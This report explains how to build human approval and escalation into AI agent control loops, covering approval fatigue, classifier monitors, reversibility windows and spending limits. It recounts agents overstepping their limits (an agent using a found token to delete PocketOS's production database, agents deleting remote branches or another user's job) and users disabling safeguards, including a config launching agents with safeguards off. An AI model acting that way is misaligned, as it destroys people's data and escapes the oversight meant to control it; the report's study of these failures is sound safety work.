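# Designing human escalation and oversight into the control loops of AI agents

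## How an agent's control loop works and where a person can enter it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions and using the result of each action to choose the next. Coding agents edit files and run tests, and customer-service agents look up orders and pay refunds. Companies that deploy agents usually want people to decide some cases, because the model can misread a situation or be tricked, and a wrong payment or a closed account does real harm. Escalation means handing such a decision to a person, called the reviewer.

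Nobody can review everything a busy agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases its human oversight principle on this limit: as chains of actions grow longer, approving each one becomes impossible, so people have to make decisions at defined points. How an agent runs determines which points are available.

### One turn of the loop

An imaginary online retailer has customer-service agents that can issue refunds, change delivery addresses and close accounts. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a $180 refund.

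Software first assembles the model's context, meaning all the text the model will read: the retailer's instructions, the refund policy, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the model then either writes a final message to the user or issues a tool call, which is a structured request for an action outside the model. Here the model requests a look-up of the order. The software runs the look-up, adds the record to the context and queries the model again. The model then requests a refund, giving the order number, the amount and the card to credit. The software passes this request to the payment system, adds the confirmation to the context and queries the model a third time. The model tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the loop ends because this reply contains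 no tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's answer a turn, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The software that does this work around the model is called the harness. *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its own coding agent, also uses the word for the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. This division matters for oversight because the model only produces text. Its refund request moves no money until the harness acts on it, and before acting, the harness can run any check a programmer has written, such as confirming that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. Anthropic's developer documentation describes "hooks" for this purpose, which are pieces of code that intercept a tool call before it runs and can change or block it.

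After a check, an action may have to wait for a decision at a point in the loop called an approval gate. In the review that Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe in *Agent-Native Applications*, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the answer. The harness can return a refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, so the agent can continue and offer the customer a replacement machine instead. Because all of this happens in the harness, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a harness setting that can be adjusted for each tool, rather than as a fixed property of the agent. The retailer could let the same model change addresses freely but make it wait for approval before closing any account.

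### Four places where a person can enter

A person can first enter the loop before the agent acts, by approving a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model in Claude Code's plan mode reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits until the user accepts the proposal. Plans suit large jobs with many similar steps. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, a manager can approve "refund everyone who bought this model in March" once, instead of approving 900 refunds. But a plan leaves out the details of execution. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a particular call. Even a sensible recall plan would not prevent a refund of $1,800 to a customer who paid $180.

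Approving the action itself closes that gap, because the reviewer sees the exact amount and the exact card. But someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. One way to reduce the load is to leave out look-ups and show people only the calls that change something. *SABER* (2025) offers some support for this. It analysed runs of three models on simulated airline and retail customer service, separating state-changing steps, such as a refund or a cancellation, from steps that only gather information. Each additional deviation in the state-changing steps cut the odds of success by 87 to 96% on the retail tasks and by 55 to 92% on the airline tasks. Part of that effect comes from the benchmark's scoring, which includes comparing the final database with the correct one, but a wrong final database is also roughly what a retailer wants to avoid.

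A person can also interrupt a run that is already under way. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish. Interrupting requires someone to be watching, and it can only prevent what hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of sessions in which users automatically approved every action rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but the reasons for interrupting were mostly mundane. The most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent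 that was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), so the figures don't show that people watching an agent catch dangerous actions.

The last place a person can enter the loop is after the agent has acted. Claude Code's accept-edits mode lets the agent change files without asking, and the user reviews the changes later. This works for files because the harness saves a copy before each edit and can restore it, but it cannot do the same for a remote database or a live deployment. Whether later review is useful therefore depends on the reversibility window, the time during which someone can still prevent or undo an action at acceptable cost. The retailer can correct a wrong delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action.

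### Who starts an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as holding every refund above $200 for a person to review. Claude Code has "ask rules" of this kind, which force a prompt even when the agent is otherwise running without prompts. Rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they cover only the cases their writer foresaw.

An automated reviewer (a model or rule set that judges proposed actions) can respond to situations that no rule names. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model checks most commands before they run and blocks those it judges risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user. Luo and Leon-Garcia add a trigger for the run as a whole. The coordinating software calls for a person when costs are piling up or the pattern of activity looks odd, even if each step passed on its own.

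The agent can also ask for human input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent partly by its ability to halt on failure and hand control back to the user. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, while the largest group, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches. An agent that asks good questions about the task may still fail to ask about a refund it has wrongly concluded is fine, so its requests are useful but not enough on their own to trigger human review.

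Finally, a person can start the escalation, by interrupting or, in customer service, by typing that they want to talk to a human.

### The user as reviewer, or a staffed team

In coding tools, the person who set the task usually also reviews the work. That person knows what they wanted, is often looking at the screen, and suffers if the code breaks. Claude Code used to ask that person for approval before running commands or changing files, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the constant clicking led to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a classifier does most of the checking.

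The retailer can't use this arrangement because its agent talks to customers, who shouldn't approve their own refunds. Asking customers to confirm the details catches misunderstandings but not fraud. The retailer needs employees who answer requests from many agents at once, about customers they have never dealt with.

Robotaxi companies run their fleets this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43. One person can cover that many cars because the staff do not watch them continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question, a person answers, and the software can use or reject the advice.

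*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven driverless-vehicle companies, says that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so how much the cars rely on them is unknown. Two of its other findings apply to any staffed team. First, several companies said their cars are often designed to default to a safe stop, typically at the roadside, if they cannot reach a person in time. Second, the person's answer can be wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car, which the company says can reject bad advice, relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

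### The retailer's numbers

The retailer's agents take 2,000 actions an hour, counting refunds, address changes and account closures but not look-ups. Three reviewers are on duty, and each case takes about three minutes because the reviewer has to read the conversation and order history before deciding.

Reviewing every action would take 6,000 minutes of work an hour, or a hundred reviewers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that routing every action through people produces rubber-stamp approvals, so hiring 97 more reviewers might not add much safety. The retailer's three reviewers can decide at most 60 cases an hour, which is 3% of the actions, or about one in 33. A prototype by Luo and Leon-Garcia requested reviews more often than that. Its research assistant triggered about one review for every 13 tool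 calls, and its supply-chain application about one for every three or four, counting look-ups. A script approved all of those requests automatically, so the prototype shows how quickly requests accumulate but not how well people answer them.

Choosing those 60 cases can go wrong in two ways. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors in a simulated back office, puts both into its instructions. Before each irreversible action the supervisor must let the agent proceed or step in, and it loses credit for disturbing a run that would have succeeded as well as for letting a mistake through. The corresponding measures are the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the system stops or escalates. Suppose that 20 of the retailer's 2,000 actions in an hour are dangerous, say refunds to hijacked accounts:

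| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to a reviewer | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Let through | 4 | 1,936 | 1,940 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 44 out of 1,980, or 2.2%. Overall accuracy would be a bad substitute for these two rates, since a system that escalated nothing would classify 99% of the actions correctly while missing every dangerous one.

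Harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones, so the false-alarm rate largely sets the reviewers' workload. If it rose from 2.2% to 5%, reviewers would face 99 false alarms and 115 cases in all, nearly twice what they can handle. Reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly approved 4 of the 16 dangerous cases they saw, 8 of the 20 would get through. The miss rate of the whole arrangement, which is the figure the retailer should care about, would then be 40%.

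The retailer has to make seven decisions before launch. Their order matters because it is hard to set a threshold before deciding which actions are dangerous, and staffing depends on how many cases are escalated.

1. Which actions need a person at all, given that a wrong address is easier to repair than a refund to a thief.
2. Where to enforce the wait, so that an agent cannot skip it.
3. At what threshold of risk a case goes to a reviewer.
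4. What filters the cases first, if 2,000 actions have to shrink to 60.
5. Who answers, and how many of them the busiest hour requires.
6. How the agent pauses, what the reviewer sees, and what happens to the customer in the meantime.
7. How to test whether the reviewers catch the dangerous cases that reach them.

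## Why human approval weakens as requests accumulate

The 40% miss rate in the retailer's example is based on the assumption that reviewers would refuse 12 of the 16 dangerous cases they saw. Real reviewers may do much worse. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which people refused only about one dangerous request in seven.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment as part of its case for letting a classifier, rather than the user, check most commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the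 tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that it allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
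|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the testers or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 of those, instead of 6, if their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's. The testers also approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, which matters to anyone who plans to let people overrule an automated reviewer. If the testers had been able to overrule auto mode and had behaved the same way, they would have released 85% of the commands it blocked, although a prompt that mentioned the block might have made them more careful.

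Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Load therefore cut the human block rate to roughly a third, but shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

These figures may not apply in other settings. Anthropic sells the product that did well and published the result to justify changing a default. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or led them to assume that nothing in the test environment mattered. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, or how many sessions lie behind the 17% and the 5%. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked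 fastest.

There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database without the user's explicit request appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users and their tasks may explain part of the gap. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic more cautiously described the switch to auto mode as arguably a regression for someone who approves every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

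If the retailer's reviewers caught 17% of the 16 dangerous cases they saw, they would stop about 3, and 17 of the hour's 20 dangerous actions would get through. At 5%, they would stop about one. Both rates are probably too low for these reviewers, because they have three minutes for each case and more than a quarter of their cases are dangerous. But the retailer can't assume that they will stop 12.

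### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the August announcement. These rates alone don't show that users approve carelessly, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reader would accept nearly all of them too. Users don't agree to everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must come from the difference between the two questions, because a user can turn down a safe plan if they prefer another design. Still, people seem to engage more with a description of a whole piece of work than with one line of shell code.

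Many users have also been removing the prompts. An allow-rule lets every command that matches a pattern run without a prompt. A rule covering all commands that start with "python" allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules for Python and similar interpreters amount to the same thing. About 62% had used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

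OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

Some of these shortcuts end in damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some reports fall under both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Users who lost nothing had no reason to file a report,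 so these counts don't measure how risky the shortcuts are on average.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Each harmless prompt gives the user a little more reason to think the next one is safe to approve without reading. The problem predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs because they looked like familiar boilerplate.

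Developers describe their approval of agents' requests weakening in the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, but the true share may be lower because people tend to overrate their own diligence. Three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

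A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the checks had visibly failed in the task immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed almost the same share of hidden defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

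### Rare dangers

People are also bad at finding rare things, even when they are trying, and dangerous requests are rare in coding work. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 that would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer refused 7 of those. If those decisions were correct, only about one in a hundred of the requests sent to a person would have deserved refusal.

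Psychologists have studied this problem with visual search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in displays of a dozen letters. In the main trials, only one display in ten contained a T. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets this rare. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

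People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that did not remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Adding a second searcher has given mixed results. The students did improve when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target and told them afterwards where it was. Later experiments in the series suggest that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common. They helped mainly with targets that looked like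 the ones in the extra displays.

Judging a refund takes more than spotting a letter, so these miss rates don't transfer directly. The principle probably does, and one study of agent approval fits it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those 7, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The rate rises to 68% without one of the 7, a harmless-looking phone call to the airport that 88% of them allowed. Rarity is only one possible reason for the difference, since Yan's sessions were also short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants were different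 people doing a different task.

The retailer's queue is closer to Yan's simulation in this respect, because 16 of its 60 hourly cases are dangerous. Reviewers who caught 59.6% of them would stop 9 or 10, and about half of all dangerous actions would get through. The share of dangerous cases in the queue depends on how well the retailer chooses which actions to escalate. If it escalated 60 actions an hour at random, fewer than one an hour would be dangerous.

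### Growing volume

More requests leave less time for each one. If the retailer's agents went from 2,000 to 4,000 actions an hour and it selected cases for review the same way, its three reviewers would face 120 cases an hour instead of 60. Either customers would wait or each case would get 90 seconds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair itself, so the gap overstates the extra time spent checking.

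People also become worse at spotting problems the longer they watch for them. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that companies may do little to prevent further misses by reminding reviewers to be careful.

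Unlike the brief signals in Mackworth's task, an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between watching for brief signals and screening X-rays, which stay in view for as long as the reader wants. The vigilance results are therefore better evidence that attention fades than of how fast it would fade in an approval queue.

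Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why detection falls. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. *Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate alone can't separate these explanations. In approval, a reviewer who can no longer tell a dangerous request from a safe one needs clearer information, but one who can tell and has become reluctant to refuse because each refusal means more work needs refusing to take less work. Telling the two apart in Anthropic's experiment would require knowing how often testers refused harmless commands.

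Reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee better answers. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring the decision, and when the prompts came they approved 67% of the overreach. They also felt as much in control as the other participants. The number of prompts is still part of the problem, and simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggest that escalating more can make a system less safe. But cutting prompts helps only if the person judges the remaining ones well.

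### Loss of skill and awareness

A supervisor's loss of skill can take years, while the other mechanisms can set in within hours or weeks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." As a machine takes over routine work, its human supervisor gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

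Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that supervisors who no longer do the work lose the skill needed to judge it, and that those who only answer prompts also lose situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on and why. A retailer's reviewer who used to handle refunds knows what an ordinary complaint about a broken coffee machine looks like, but someone who has only seen escalated cases may not. If they join a conversation at the refund request, they may also miss that the customer changed the delivery and email addresses ten minutes earlier.

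Skill seems to matter. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that reviewers need knowledge of the work more than experience with the tool. Reviewers also can't be relied on to notice when a task exceeds their skill. In 79% of cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

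The evidence that supervising agents erodes reviewers' skill is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on older automation research, developers' self-reports and early studies of people using chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how quickly skill declines, and no experiment they cite follows the same people reviewing agents' actions over months.

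They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, approvals from tired users reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, experienced Claude Code users let more sessions run without approvals than newer users, but they also interrupted more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

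This is evidence against the idea that people simply give up, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can fall while results improve, so neither a rising nor a falling rate is a reliable measure of oversight.

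The pattern also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, but in other fields checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it. A developer who watches an agent edit files can stop it and restore the old version. The retailer's agents complete refunds in seconds, in conversations no employee is watching, so the retailer can't count on anyone to interrupt them.

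### What adding oversight late makes worse

Habituation, rarity, volume and loss of skill would weaken an approval gate no matter how early it was built. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and warn that relying heavily on user approval creates a high risk that people will ignore warnings or grant too much permission. That criticism applies to approval schemes in general, but some other problems arise only when oversight is planned after the agent is already running.

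The most serious problem is that the agent may already have broad access. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, many users had blanket allow-rules that would have let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore ignores those rules, but Anthropic admits that its list of them will inevitably be incomplete. The rules also stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. When auto mode later became the default, Anthropic left pinned defaults unchanged. The retailer would have a similar problem if it launched its agents with a credential that could refund any order. A gate added later to the refund tool would not restrict other software that used the same credential.

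The system may also have no way to pause. Claude Code can run without an interactive screen, for example inside an automated job, where nobody is there to approve its actions. The harness ends the process after repeated blocks. If the retailer's payment software required an immediate yes or no, holding a refund for three minutes might make the request fail, and customers used to instant refunds would complain.

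Staffing and habits are also harder to change after launch. A company that adds an approval queue without hiring reviewers will probably give the cases to people who already have full-time jobs. Users who have spent months clicking "yes" on prompts, or who have turned them off, bring those habits to whatever replaces the prompts.

Because of such concerns, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the mental demands of oversight as a design requirement from the start. No published study appears to have directly compared oversight designed in from the start with oversight added later. Yan compared three permission designs but built all three for the experiment, and Anthropic compared people with a classifier. A direct test would give similar reviewers the same cases under two arrangements, one with narrow access and a working pause from the first day and one with both added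 later.

There are strong practical reasons to plan oversight early for access, pausing and staff. The case is much weaker for the quality of the reviewer's judgement, because approval prompts were Claude Code's default long before auto mode and people still accepted nearly all of them.

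## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The retailer first has to decide which actions need human involvement. That depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in allied countries, recommends that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that they classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

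### Listing tools and credentials

Sorting starts with a list of everything the agent can do, which is often more than it is supposed to do. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had found an access token (a password for software) on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete stored data.

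The inventory therefore has to cover credentials as well as tools, including credentials the agent might find in files it can read. For each credential, the retailer should record everything the service would accept from it, whatever its original purpose. It then answers five questions about each action:

1. Can anyone undo it, and if so, who?
2. Until when?
3. At what cost in money, work and inconvenience to customers?
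4. How many people or systems does it affect?
5. Who has the authority to order it?

Asking the last question catches mistakes that the others miss. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Likewise, the retailer's customers can close only their own accounts.

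*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo: someone has recorded the whole earlier state, the party the agent acts for can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of every refund meets the first condition but doesn't recover the money.

### The reversibility window

People can undo most actions for a while. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes this reversibility window as the time in which someone can undo the action "without compounding cost".

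When the retailer's software holds an email in an outbox for ten minutes, anyone with access can cancel it without consequence before it goes out. Once the email is delivered, it can't be undone, because a second email correcting it won't make the customer forget the first.

Suppose the retailer's payment company settles all refunds at midnight. An employee has nine hours to cancel a refund issued at 3 p.m. After that, the retailer has to ask the customer for the money back, which may work with an honest customer but not with a thief.

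Deleting a database with no backup can't be undone. With a backup, the deletion can be undone for as long as the retailer keeps the copy, but restoring it takes time and loses whatever people entered after the copy was made. The backup also has to survive the deletion. PocketOS's founder said that Railway kept backups in the same storage volume as the data, so they were deleted along with it.

The time available to undo a deletion can also depend on how someone carries it out. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that a deletion made through the company's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, while one sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway eventually recovered the data, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, PocketOS was at first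 led to believe that recovery was impossible. The deletion fails the second of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions because PocketOS needed Railway's help to recover the data, and it could not have counted on that help.

Undoing an action can also do damage once other people have built on the result, so an action can stop being cleanly reversible well before its backup expires. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all four test files. Merging the versions preserved it, but when both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved.

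The window also sets the deadline for any human decision. If parcels leave the warehouse 40 minutes after an order, reviewing address changes every two hours is mostly pointless. Besanson argues that if nobody can answer an escalated request within the window, the system should refuse the action.

### Four treatments

The retailer can use these answers to assign each action one of four treatments: run freely, run and be reviewed afterwards, wait for approval, or never run.

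An agent can act without human review when it is only looking something up or when the worst outcome is trivial. This may cover most of what an agent does, since only 0.8% of the tool calls sampled in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study looked irreversible.

Running an action first and reviewing it afterwards suits actions whose mistakes people can easily repair if they find them in time. The customer doesn't have to wait, but the same three reviewers also handle approvals, so the retailer will probably be able to review only a sample. If nobody reviews an action while its mistakes can still be repaired, the result is the same as letting it run freely.

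Requiring approval makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to repair. But it delays every honest customer whose request needs approval, and the experiments on approval suggest that reviewers may still approve a dangerous request.

A ban doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It suits actions that no customer-service task requires, such as refunding more than the customer paid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends banning agents from changing their own privileges. An employee with a legitimate reason to take a banned action can still do it without the agent.

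When choosing between these treatments, the retailer has to consider how much harm an action could do as well as whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse or compensate for. By default, they forbid an agent to take any action in the last class on its own. That class includes deliberately sending content to outsiders, so the rule, taken literally, would make a customer-service agent wait for approval before every reply. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that an action someone can compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime.

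### Moving an action to a lighter treatment

Instead of adding a reviewer, the retailer can often change the action, for example by delaying it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began holding every deletion for 48 hours, including deletions of backups. Abdelwahab describes this approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If the retailer deactivates a closed account immediately but keeps its data for 30 days, a mistaken closure is only an inconvenience, so closures no longer need approval in advance. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake, so the retailer should notify the customer of the closure at an address the agent can't change.

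Backups work similarly for data. Waghmare and Sufi let a backup move an action to a lighter class only if the system confirms, before the action runs, that the backup exists. A backup can't reverse a payment or the leak of a file.

A spending cap limits the loss when an undo fails. For actions that someone can compensate for at a known cost, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows a pre-approved budget instead of individual approval. For example, a manager might let the agents pay small refunds after deciding that the retailer can afford to lose $200 on a false claim but not $2,000.

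Narrower credentials remove actions from the inventory. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. If a refund credential works only for orders placed by the logged-in customer, the retailer's reviewers never have to catch a refund on someone else's order.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine. The same command aimed at a public repository publishes the code, and deleting it later doesn't remove the copies other people have made. Only the destination differs, so a rule that allows "upload" allows both.

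The request behind an action matters too. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Permission to delete one's own copies doesn't imply permission to delete shared work, so Claude Code's block rules are based on both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it.

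Labels from a tool's maker are only partly helpful. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own draft classification of 481 tools. The labels and the draft differed on 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Neither the labels nor the draft can be assumed correct. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, so people who classify actions should expect to disagree about risk.

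The inventory should therefore list uses of a tool in separate rows when their consequences differ. Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its most serious use, then make exceptions for narrowly defined safe forms. The exceptions have to describe what is safe. For example, a database command that starts with "SELECT" normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so the first word is not enough to justify an exception.

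### Small actions that add up

Suppose the retailer's agents can pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. A dishonest customer who works this out can report four $190 items as broken and collect $760, because each refund is under the limit.

A cumulative limit applies to the total over a period. Before each refund, the harness adds the new amount to what the customer has received in the past 30 days. With a limit of $200, the first $190 refund goes through. The second would bring the total to $380, so it waits for approval. The total has to cover every agent and conversation, because a customer can open a new chat. The harness also has to reserve the amount before it pays. Otherwise two agents could check the same total at the same moment and issue refunds that together exceed the limit.

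The customer can get around this limit by opening 20 accounts and collecting $190 on each, or $3,800 in all. A limit on the retailer's total refunds wouldn't catch that, because $3,800 is too little to stand out among the day's ordinary refunds. The retailer needs limits on things the accounts are likely to share, such as a delivery address. A limit on total refunds is still useful against problems such as a software fault that makes every agent refund every complaint.

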